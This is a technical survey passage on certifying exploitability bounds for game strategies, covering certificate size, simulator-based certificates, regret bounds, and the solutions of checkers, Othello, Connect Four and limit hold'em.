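Suppose we now look one move into the larger game. B moves first and has three options, and we know from the rules that A can win at most 0.05 after the first. We extend B's strategy so that B always picks this option. Entering the larger game now earns A at most 0.05, which is less than 1/18, so ε falls to zero. Both strategies are exactly optimal, although we know almost nothing about the larger game. B's other two options could lead to trees of any size, but A can't force B to choose them.

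### Where the square root comes from

In a game like chess or Go, where nothing is hidden, a player never needs to randomize. To prove that player 1 can guarantee some result, we need only one good move at each of player 1's positions and every possible reply to it. If the players alternate and always have $b$ legal moves, a game of $d$ moves has $N=b^d$ endings, but this proof covers only about $b^{d/2}=\sqrt N$ of them. A second proof of the same size shows that player 2 can stop player 1 from doing better. With ten legal moves and games of ten moves, the two proofs together cover about 200,000 endings out of ten billion.

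Alpha-beta search, the standard search method in chess programs, stops examining a move once it finds a reply that refutes the move. If the search always tries the best move first, the part of the tree it visits is a certificate of about this size.

Zhang and Sandholm also get certificates of nearly square-root size in games where each player makes a single hidden choice. Such a game may have only one equilibrium, in which both players mix all their options, so an exact certificate may need the whole payoff table. An approximate certificate needs much less. If we draw a modest number of options at random from an equilibrium strategy and mix them evenly, the result performs almost as well, just as a small poll can estimate the opinion of a large country. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options, divided by ε². The certificate then covers every option of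 one player against the few sampled for the other, and vice versa, which takes about $\sqrt N\log N/\varepsilon^2$ entries.

### Repeated matching pennies

The saving can disappear when players learn things between hidden choices. Zhang and Sandholm's example is $T$ rounds of matching pennies, with each round worth $1/T$ of a point. After each round, player 2 learns player 1's choice, but player 1 does not learn player 2's. The tree has $N=4^T$ endings.

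Because player 2 watches for patterns, player 1 has to be unpredictable in almost every round, whatever has happened before. Zhang and Sandholm prove that in any ε-equilibrium, player 1's choices contain at least $T(1-2\varepsilon)$ bits of randomness. With 100 rounds and ε = 0.01, the minimum is 98 bits, the randomness of 98 fair coin flips. Player 1 must therefore randomize over an enormous number of sequences, and the certificate has to include nearly all of them against every sequence player 2 might try. Where it leaves out the remaining rounds, the optimistic bound is calculated as if player 2 wins all of them.

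One obvious way to make a certificate smaller is to cut off the last few rounds. If both players choose evenly and we cut the last $r$ rounds, ε is $r/T$ and the trunk has $4^{T-r}=N^{1-\varepsilon}$ endings. With 100 rounds, cutting one gives ε = 0.01 and leaves a quarter of the tree, about 4 × 10<sup>59</sup> endings. The square root of the full tree's number of endings is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Zhang and Sandholm prove that every certificate needs on the order of $N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ nodes, so none can be fundamentally smaller.

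A few fixed plans are enough in a one-shot game because the opponent has no chance to react. Here, after a few rounds, player 2 can work out which plan player 1 is following and win the remaining rounds. This problem doesn't arise in games with perfect information, because a player with a winning move loses nothing by being predictable.

Zhang and Sandholm also bound the certificate size for games between these extremes. Let $D$ be the largest number of different sequences of observations and actions that a player could have by the end of the game while following one deterministic plan. A player who learns nothing during the game has $D=1$. Under the same assumptions about the shape of the tree, there is a certificate of size about $\sqrt N\,D^2\log N/\varepsilon^2$. This is smaller than the tree only if $D$ grows more slowly than the fourth root of $N$.

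### Finding a small certificate

The best strategies for a given trunk come from solving it twice, with any solver. Player 1's strategy comes from the version in which player 1 receives each cut's lower bound, and player 2's comes from the version in which player 1 receives each cut's upper bound. The difference between the two game values is ε.

To decide where to explore next, Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm takes each player's strategy from the version that is more favorable to that player. It expands the cuts that these two optimistic strategies reach when they play each other. In the example above, A's optimistic strategy enters the larger game, so the algorithm explores it. Once the algorithm finds the option that limits A to 0.05, A's optimistic strategy no longer enters the larger game, and the algorithm stops with ε = 0.

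The algorithm may explore much more than it needs to. Zhang and Sandholm prove that even with the whole tree available, finding the smallest certificate is as hard as set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. In their construction, player 1 secretly picks a set and player 2 tries to name an item outside it. Player 2 can also leave at the start for a small fixed payoff. If player 1 randomizes among sets that together cover the whole list, player 2 has no safe item to name and does better to leave. The certificate needs to include only the sets player 1 randomizes among, so a smallest certificate gives a smallest cover. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain logarithmic factor of the smallest size.

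A more basic difficulty in exploring an unknown game is that the search can take time exponential in the size of the smallest certificate. Suppose player 1 enters 30 binary digits and wins if they match a hidden code. Otherwise, player 2 decides who wins. The certificate is a single path of 30 moves, but the rest of the tree gives no information about where it is, so a search may have to try most of the billion possible codes.

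### Certificates in small games, and what they imply for large ones

Zhang and Sandholm ran the algorithm until ε was zero, up to the solver's numerical precision. In Goofspiel, two players bid for a series of prizes with cards numbered from 1 to $k$, using each card once. Normally both bids are hidden and the players learn only who won. In the perfect-information version, the second player sees the first player's bid. Zhang and Sandholm also used a version of Leduc hold'em with no limit on the number of raises, which makes the tree infinite. The sizes given for Leduc count only the part of the tree with at most 12 raises in a row, and the algorithm never went beyond that part. The last column gives the size of the certificate after removing every node that neither player could reach by deviating alone.

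| Game | Nodes in the full tree | Explored | After removing unneeded nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, perfect information, 4 cards | 2,229 | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Goofspiel, perfect information, 5 cards | 55,731 | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| Goofspiel, perfect information, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids, 4 cards | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids, 5 cards | 55,731 | 20.5% | 15.3% |
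| Goofspiel, hidden bids, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids, random prize order, 5 cards | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| Leduc hold'em, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

With perfect information, the reduced certificates are all about three times the square root of the tree's size. With hidden bids, the share of the tree explored also falls as the game grows, but much more slowly. In the six-card game, the algorithm explored 266,756 nodes, or about $N^{0.86}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes in the tree. If the same exponent held for a game with 10<sup>161</sup> nodes, roughly the size of the largest no-limit hold'em game, the certificate would need around 10<sup>138</sup> nodes. This is a crude extrapolation from tiny games, but the exponent would have to be far lower to make a practical difference.

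Go has perfect information, so a search could in principle visit only about the square root of the number of positions. A similar saving helped researchers solve checkers. But Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and visiting the square root of that, 10<sup>85</sup>, at three billion per second would take about 10<sup>68</sup> years. This estimate is optimistic, because the game tree has more nodes than there are legal positions and the saving requires trying the best moves first.

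These certificates also come with their own strategies, so certifying an existing program is a different task. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to find the smallest trunk that works for a given pair of strategies. Many programs give some probability to every legal action, so every cut raises the bound. Suppose a no-limit program enters a branch once in 100 hands and roughly breaks even there. If the only known limit on its losses in that branch is its stack of 200 big blinds, cutting the branch adds about two big blinds per hand to the bound, more than a player loses by always folding.

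### Games available only as a simulator

The 2020 algorithm requires access to any point in the game tree and to the exact probabilities of chance events. Many simulators only allow play from start to finish. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) adapts certificates to such simulators, although the simulator must still supply payoff bounds for each position.

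Their method estimates the chance probabilities from the outcomes seen so far and widens the payoff bounds to allow for sampling error. At a chance event $h$ with $|A_h|$ outcomes, seen $t_h$ times in $t$ playthroughs, the bounds move outward by a fraction

$$\rho(h)=\sqrt{\frac{|A_h|\log 2+\log(t^2C_t\,n)}{2t_h}}$$

of the payoff range beyond that point. Here $C_t$ is the number of chance events in the trunk and $n$ is the number of players. Take a two-player game whose trunk has one coin flip. After 10,000 playthroughs that all include the flip, the bounds move by about 3% of the range. If only 100 of them reached it, the bounds move by 32%.

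All the bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-2/t^2$, so after 1,000 playthroughs the chance that any of them fails is at most two in a million. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method with this kind of guarantee can shrink ε faster than $\sqrt{\log t/t}$ in general, and their method matches that rate. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes more than 100 times as many playthroughs.

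In tests on four-card Goofspiel and 13-rank Leduc hold'em, whose trees have 54,421 and 166,366 nodes, the method produced a nontrivial certificate in fewer playthroughs than the tree has nodes. "Nontrivial" means only that ε was smaller than the full range of payoffs, 20 points in Goofspiel and 26 in Leduc. In StarCraft, the obvious payoff bounds wherever the tree is cut off are a win and a loss, so a certificate would have to cover almost everything that could happen against the certified strategy.

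### A certificate for a table of simulated payoffs

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) applies a similar idea to network defense. The method builds up pools of attack and defense policies and estimates the payoff of each pairing. Estimating a payoff by simulation takes many runs, so the method simulates some pairings and predicts the others with a learned model.

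To certify the resulting strategies, they assume that any deviation to an unsimulated pairing earns the maximum payoff, and they add a margin for noise in the simulated payoffs. The unsimulated pairings can't affect the bound if every policy on each side has been simulated against every policy in the other side's mixture. With 21 policies per side, this takes 80 of the 441 pairings if each mixture uses two policies, and 360 if each uses 12.

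They tested the certificate on three artificial games with payoffs between 0 and 1, where they could calculate the true exploitability. Because these games are not zero-sum, exploitability here means the most that either side could gain by changing only its own strategy. The certificate was valid in all 48 runs but very loose. Average true exploitability ranged from 0.017 to 0.062. The certificate averaged 0.52 in a game where players divide soldiers among battlefields, and about 0.94 in the other two, which is nearly useless because neither side can gain more than 1.

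About half a point of the bound was a margin for noise, because each pairing had only four simulator runs. More runs would tighten the bound. For the games that need 80 pairings, Lanier and colleagues calculate that a bound of 0.25 takes 1,280 runs, 0.10 takes 8,080 and 0.05 takes 32,640. Certifying 0.05 therefore takes about 18 times as many runs as simulating all 441 pairings four times each, which takes 1,764.

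Their paper also gives bounds four to six times tighter than the standard one. In the conclusion, they describe these bounds as needing no access to the true payoffs, but they explain in the body that the bounds include the difference between estimated and true payoffs, so they can't serve as certificates. Lanier and colleagues also tried using the optimistic payoffs while solving the game, much as Zhang and Sandholm do when they explore. Each unsimulated pairing then looked ideal until they simulated it, and they had to fill in at least 90% of the table.

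The certificate covers only the policies in the two pools. A newly trained attack policy could do better than all of them, like the air attack in the simplified StarCraft game.

### Regret from self-play

Self-play algorithms like CFR produce an upper bound as they run. Let $R_1$ be how much more player 1 would have won over $T$ rounds of training with the best single strategy in hindsight, and define $R_2$ the same way for player 2. In a zero-sum game the players' actual winnings cancel when we add the two regrets. Writing $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ for the average strategies, we get

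$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_{s_1}u_1(s_1,\bar s_2)-\min_{s_2}u_1(\bar s_1,s_2)=b_1(\bar s_2)+b_2(\bar s_1).$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two exploitabilities. CFR doesn't store $R_1$ and $R_2$, but the positive regrets it stores at each information set total at least $R_1 + R_2$. Dividing that total by $T$ therefore gives an upper bound on the sum of the exploitabilities without a best-response calculation.

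However, the maximum and minimum cover only strategies in the game that the algorithm ran on. Regrets measured in an abstraction therefore don't bound exploitability in the real game, which is why Johanson's limit hold'em strategies could be nearly perfect within their abstractions and still highly exploitable. Versions of CFR that sample the tree are also limited by the game's size, because their guarantees are vacuous until the algorithm has touched at least as many information sets as the game contains (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020).

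Regret alone is not enough to bound exploitability when the game isn't zero-sum. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café or in a park. Meeting at the café is worth 2 to the first friend and 1 to the second, the park is worth 1 and 2, and missing each other is worth nothing. During training they alternate between meeting at the café and meeting in the park, so each averages 1.5. Either friend would have averaged at most 1 by always going to the same place, so neither has any regret. But if each friend independently follows their average strategy, choosing each place half the time, they miss each other half the time and average 0.75. The first friend could then gain 0.25 by always going to the café.

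Li and Huang (2026), in *When Are We Near Nash?*, prove that in two-player games, a player's true gain equals their regret plus a correction, which is their average payoff in training minus their payoff when both players use their average strategies. For the first friend, regret is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the correction is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, so the true gain is 0.25. Li and Huang derive a certificate from this identity and extend it to more players and to solvers that update one player at a time.

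The certificate was tested on 64 versions of Leduc hold'em in which tied players get back only part of their bets, so the game isn't zero-sum. Sixteen solvers ran on each version, and the strategies with the smallest certificate were kept. In 57 versions, the certificate showed that neither player could gain more than 0.00001 by deviating. Where the true gain was large enough to measure reliably, the certificate was typically about 1.4 times the true gain. An earlier type of bound was typically about 1,300 times the true gain. In three-player Leduc, the certificate was 0.00000283.

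These bounds are tight enough to be useful, but they don't reduce the amount of the game that the solver has to visit. The certificate requires running totals for every possible ending, and keeping them added about 28% to the solver's running time. Calculating the players' possible gains exactly took 0.15 milliseconds in the same game, so it was faster to run the solver without the certificate and do this calculation at each checkpoint.

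### Certifying a strategy before playing it

A program that adapts to its opponents has no single strategy to certify. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) therefore certify each new strategy before the program uses it. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and looks for statistically reliable departures from equilibrium in the opponent's play. It then computes a counter-strategy and measures its exploitability with an exact best response in the full game. If the exploitability is above a chosen limit, the program rejects the strategy and tries a more cautious one.

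The guarantee holds even if the program misjudges its opponent. The program may win less than it could have, but it can't lose more per hand on average than the certificate allows, apart from a small error in the estimated game value. In Leduc hold'em with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the most exploitable strategy the program played was exploitable for just under that limit. Another method used the same information about opponents but played a full best response half the time, and one of its strategies was exploitable for 2.04 chips.

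Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents that adapted to it, including one that computed a best response to each new strategy. In 36,000 hands across three small games, the program's expected loss never exceeded the certificate by more than the solver's tolerance. In the worst hand against the best-responding opponent, the expected loss and the certificate were both 0.0633 chips.

The check took between 3 and 22 milliseconds, while computing a counter-strategy took between 4 and 35 seconds. The check was this fast only because the games are tiny. Even the larger of the two Leduc games has only 780 information sets. Every check traverses the entire game tree, which nobody can do for no-limit hold'em.

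## Complete solutions: checkers, Othello and limit hold'em

Researchers have examined enough of checkers, Othello and limit hold'em to find strategies whose exploitability is zero in the first two games and very close to zero in the third, but no-limit hold'em is too large to examine in full.

### Levels of solution

In 1994 Victor Allis distinguished ultra-weak, weak and strong solutions. Bowling and colleagues later added "essentially weakly solved" for poker, and *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) added a level between weak and strong.

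| Level | What researchers know | Exploitability of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The game value | No strategy needed |
| Essentially weak | A strategy for each player that almost achieves the game value | Too small to detect in a human lifetime of play |
| Weak | A strategy for each player that achieves at least the game value from the start | Zero |
| Semi-strong | The same, plus the best reply to every mistake the opponent makes | Zero |
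| Strong | The value and the best move in every legal position | Zero |

An ultra-weak solution gives no guarantee about how well any program plays. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, a short argument proves that the first player can win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

Exploitability doesn't distinguish between the last three levels, because it measures only what a perfect opponent can gain from the start of the game. Suppose perfect play leads to a draw, but the opponent blunders into a lost position. A strategy from a weak solution may then only draw, and its exploitability is still zero. Bowling and colleagues note that a strong solution isn't well defined in poker, because positions after the start have no unique value.

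### Zero exploitability and equilibrium

Proving that a strategy has zero exploitability is the same as proving that it is an equilibrium strategy. Suppose $e_1(s_1)=0$, so player 1 wins at least $v^*$ on average against every opponent. By the minimax theorem, player 2 has a strategy $s_2^*$ that holds player 1 to at most $v^*$ against any strategy player 1 uses. When $s_1$ is played against $s_2^*$, player 1 therefore averages exactly $v^*$. Neither player can gain by switching, because $s_1$ guarantees player 1 at least $v^*$ and $s_2^*$ allows at most $v^*$, so the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, both strategies in any equilibrium have zero exploitability.

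Proving that a program is unexploitable in both seats weakly solves the game, but an upper bound above zero can be proved without solving it. For example, several years before anyone solved limit hold'em, an exact best-response calculation showed that one version of Hyperborean had an exploitability of 135.4 mbb/g.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a row wins. James Allen and Allis published independent solutions 15 days apart in 1988. The first player can win by starting in the center, although a perfect opponent can delay the win until the 41st of the 42 discs.

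*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) presents a table that gives the result of every position. The program first works forward from the empty board, finding all the positions that can arise after one disc, two discs and so on. It then works backward from the full boards, marking a position as a win if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, a draw if the best available move leads to a draw, and a loss otherwise.

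The game has about 4.5 trillion positions, too many to list individually in memory. Böck's program stores them in binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no questions about the board that can describe many similar positions at once. The finished table takes 89.6 GB, or one byte for every 50 positions, and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core. As a check, Böck reproduced earlier counts of the game's positions and found that the results agreed with another group's partial solution.

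### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, roughly 100 million times as many as Connect Four. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The team searched forward from the start of the game and backward from its end until the two searches met.

In checkers, captured pieces never return to the board, so researchers could solve one-piece positions first, use those results to solve two-piece positions, and continue up to ten pieces. The resulting endgame database covers 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 GB.

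Working forward from the starting position, a managing program kept track of the unfinished proof and chose which positions to examine next. Chinook, the group's championship program, searched each one for about 15 seconds. If the result was inconclusive, a second program searched for 100 seconds with an algorithm designed for proofs. To keep the proof manageable, the manager first treated any position that Chinook scored above a threshold as a win. Once it had a proof on that assumption, it raised the threshold and extended the proof to cover positions that no longer counted as wins, repeating this until the proof no longer relied on Chinook's estimates.

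This forward search covered about 10<sup>14</sup> positions. It could skip most of the game because the proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, as in certificates for other games without hidden information. Tournament players recognise about 300 ways to play the first three moves, and the proof needed results for only 19 of them.

The project began in 1989 and ran almost continuously, with over 200 processors at its peak. Storing the whole proof would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the group kept only the top part, about ten million positions. When a user follows a line of play past the stored part, the program repeats the search from there, which takes about two minutes.

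### Errors that pass every test

A computed upper bound is only as reliable as the computation. In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) report that they used about 40% of the database computing time to look for errors, by checking that each position's value agreed with the values of the positions one move later.

Their earlier databases had passed all such tests, but when Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently computed the results for up to eight pieces in 2001, a comparison showed that Chinook's database had errors in a few thousand positions.

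A table can pass a consistency check and still be wrong when positions repeat. Suppose White's only move in one position leads to a second position, and Black's only move there leads back to the first. The moves repeat forever, so both positions are draws. But a table that lists the first as a win for White and the second as a loss for Black passes the check, because each value follows from the other. The Chinook errors may have had a different cause.

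The group also had a faulty processor, bad memory and a crashed disk. At least once a month, a checksum failed after a file was copied over the network. They wrote of the new databases, "Are the databases correct? We do not know", and hoped that someone would repeat the calculation. Ed Gilbert, whom The Checker Maven interviewed, built a separate database for up to ten pieces with at most five on each side, so the two sets of results can be compared.

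By 2007 others had verified some of the computations. Schaeffer and colleagues also argued that a remaining error probably wouldn't change the result, because a wrong value 40 moves from the start has a "vanishingly small" chance of affecting the value of the whole game. This argument is reasonable for an isolated error, but less so for a bug that affects many positions in the same way.

The argument also concerns the value of the game rather than the exploitability of the stored strategy. If that strategy relies on a wrong value for a position, it may move into a lost position. Because the strategy always makes the same moves, an opponent who knows about the mistake could repeat the moves that lead to it and win every game, even though checkers is a draw.

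### Othello

Othello players fill an 8 × 8 board with discs, flipping any opposing discs caught in a line between a new disc and another of their own. Since discs never leave the board, a database of positions with few pieces doesn't help at the end of the game. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) relied on forward search to prove that Othello is a draw.

The proof starts from the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as the same. Takizawa used Edax, an existing Othello program, to predict the result of each, then picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results would together prove a draw. To check these predictions, an algorithm selected positions with 36 empty squares, and a modified version of Edax searched each of those to the end of the game. Whenever a result differed from its estimate, the algorithm identified the further positions required,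 until the proof was complete. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

Edax searched 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. At the speed Takizawa reports, the search would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years. Othello has an estimated 10<sup>28</sup> positions, so the search covered a tiny fraction of the game.

Much of the effort went into positions where one side seemed to be well ahead. Takizawa concludes that these positions still need a proof, however large the estimated lead. Edax's estimates may have large, systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in ordinary games, and an attacker might look for such positions, as attackers did with KataGo.

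Takizawa ran most of the calculations on machines with error-correcting memory and released the software so that others can repeat any part. Such memory protects against hardware faults but not against a bug in Edax. A separately written program would be more likely to catch such a bug.

In 2026, Takizawa published a semi-strong solution of Othello on a 6 × 6 board. The table that a program needs to play contains about 97 million positions, or 0.23% of the roughly 43 billion covered by the proof that the table is correct. Someone who has only the table must therefore redo most of the work to check it. Another group had reported a strong solution of the same game in 2014, but Takizawa found no published tables for verifying it.

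### Chess and Go

Researchers have computed tables that give the exact result of chess positions with up to seven pieces, including kings, except where a player can still castle. A game starts with 32 pieces. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup> positions, so the number of checkers positions is about the square root of the number of chess positions. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but that faster computers alone may not be enough.

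Computers have solved Go on small boards, including 5 × 5, where the first player can capture the whole board, and 5 × 6. The standard board is much larger, with 361 points. These solutions don't show how exploitable KataGo is, because a solution certifies only the strategy that comes with it.

### Cepheus and limit hold'em

Limit hold'em has fewer positions than checkers, but it was harder to solve because players cannot see each other's cards. A player therefore has to mix actions in the right proportions rather than rely on a single good reply. Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015 that their program Cepheus had essentially solved the game.

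Cepheus used a variant of CFR called CFR+. In ordinary CFR, an action's total regret can become very negative. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every round. If $\Delta R^t(a)$ is the regret that round $t$ adds for action $a$, the stored total is

$$Q^t(a)=\max\{Q^{t-1}(a)+\Delta R^t(a),\,0\},$$

and the next strategy chooses actions in proportion to these totals. Suppose an action has fallen 100 chips behind, and then the opponent's play changes so that it does one chip better each round. CFR needs 100 rounds to cancel the old losses before it tries the action again, whereas CFR+ can start using it immediately. CFR+ also goes through the whole game in every round instead of sampling parts of it.

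Even after merging equivalent suits, ordinary CFR would have needed 262 terabytes to store its totals and strategy. Bowling and colleagues reduced this to 10.9 terabytes by rounding the numbers to integers, arranging similar hands next to each other and compressing the result. They split the game into 110,565 parts and distributed them over 200 computers with 24 cores each. They ran 1,579 rounds of about an hour each over 68.5 days, using 900 core-years of computing.

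Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, prove that the average strategies from CFR+ form an ε-equilibrium with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{2(|I_1|+|I_2|)\,\Delta\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt T},$$

where $|I_1|+|I_2|$ is the total number of information sets, $\Delta$ the range of payoffs, $|A|$ the largest number of actions and $T$ the number of rounds. A player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, so the range is 48. With three actions and 1,579 rounds, the formula gives about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> big blinds, which is useless as a bound. It doesn't even apply to Cepheus, which plays the strategy from the final round because the average turned out to be more exploitable.

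The useful upper bound on Cepheus's exploitability is 0.986 mbb/g, averaged over the two seats. It comes from an exact best response, computed with the accelerated method from 2011, and includes any loss caused by rounding during solving. That loss can be significant. In Rhode Island hold'em, Tammelin and colleagues tried 11 levels of precision, and with four of them the strategy's exploitability did not fall to 1 mbb/g within 2,000 rounds of solving.

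The calculation also bounds the game's value to the dealer. Cepheus wins at least 87.7 mbb/g as dealer against any opponent and holds any dealer to at most 89.7 mbb/g when it plays the other seat, so the value lies between these figures. The gap of about 2 mbb/g is the sum of Cepheus's exploitabilities in the two seats, or twice their average of 0.986.

### What "essentially" concedes

Bowling and colleagues chose their threshold by imagining a person who plays a perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over a lifetime has a standard deviation of 5 divided by the square root of the number of hands. In a normal distribution, one result in 20 falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold is therefore

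$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds per hand},$$

or 1.05 mbb/g, which they rounded down to 1. If a strategy's exploitability is below this, even a perfect opponent has at least a one-in-20 chance of finishing a lifetime of play without a profit.

A perfect opponent would still beat Cepheus on average. After 61 million hands, that opponent would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,000, and would have roughly a 6% chance of being behind.

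The threshold also depends on how quickly people play. A computer playing 1,000 hands a second would finish the same number in 17 hours. AIVAT, which removes some of the luck from results, narrowed the uncertainty in DeepStack's match by a factor of 5.5. A correction that worked equally well here would reduce the number of hands needed by a factor of 30. "Essentially solved" therefore describes what a human could detect from ordinary results, while the bound of 0.986 mbb/g holds against any opponent for any number of hands.

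### Cepheus as an opponent

With a nearly perfect strategy available, it might seem that researchers could measure any other limit program by playing it against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues tried this in 2017 with earlier programs from their own group, using two million hands for each. The figures are in mbb/g:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
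| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable program in the table, yet it lost less to Cepheus than the two older programs did. Its designers had solved their abstraction in separate pieces, which allowed a finer abstraction but gave no guarantee on exploitability. Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't target their weaknesses.

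Visitors to the group's website also played Cepheus. The top fifth of regular players, ranked on a separate set of their hands, lost 87 mbb/g to it. Hyperborean 2009 lost less than a quarter as much, although a best response would win 441 mbb/g against Hyperborean.

### What a solution leaves uncertified

A proof applies only to the rules that the researchers programmed. There are over 100 variants of checkers, and the 2007 proof covers the one popular in North America and Britain. Tournament organisers for that variant choose the first three moves at random because experts find the standard start boring. A strategy that guarantees a draw from the standard start may not cover a randomly chosen opening. Poker is no longer zero-sum when a casino takes a fee from each pot, so the equilibrium of the original game may not be an equilibrium of the new one.

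Bugs in the checking program are another risk. Bowling and colleagues tested their best-response code on small games and against independent calculations for simple strategies in limit hold'em. These tests would catch most errors in the rules or the arithmetic, but they could miss a bug that affects only complicated strategies. To check the figure of 0.986 independently, a second group would have to write its own best-response program.

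The program that people play against may also depart from the certified strategy. Takizawa's Othello player looks up its moves until 36 squares are empty, then hands over to Edax. Edax takes a long time to solve some of the remaining positions, and if a time limit forced it to move before it had solved one, the guarantee would no longer hold. For this reason, Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. The checkers program likewise needs time to reconstruct the parts of its proof that it doesn't store.

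Small faults matter in poker because the certified margin is so small. If a software fault made Cepheus fold at its first decision in one of every 500 hands, Cepheus would lose about 0.75 big blinds each time, or 1.5 mbb/g overall, which is more than the exploitability of the strategy itself. A predictable random number generator could be worse, since an opponent who knew the next action could respond to it instead of to the mixed strategy.

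### From limit to no-limit

Cepheus used about 0.8 bytes of storage per information set. The smaller of the two no-limit games in Johanson's count has 1.39 × 10<sup>48</sup> information sets, and merging equivalent suits reduces that number by a factor of at most 24. If each information set required as much storage and computation as in Cepheus, solving that game would take about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> yottabytes and 4 × 10<sup>36</sup> core-years.

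The lifetime standard would be somewhat easier to meet in no-limit, because results vary more from hand to hand. Judging by the uncertainty in DeepStack's match, the standard deviation is about 24 big blinds per hand, which would raise the threshold to about 5 mbb/g. But this would mainly reduce the number of rounds needed, and the storage requirement alone is prohibitive.

A solution would therefore need a method that doesn't handle each bet size separately. The scaling that let Brown and Sandholm handle bets of any size in Leduc hold'em doesn't work here, because stacks are limited.

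Designers can instead solve a version of no-limit hold'em with only a few bet sizes, but the resulting strategy may be highly exploitable in the full game, as Full Cards was.
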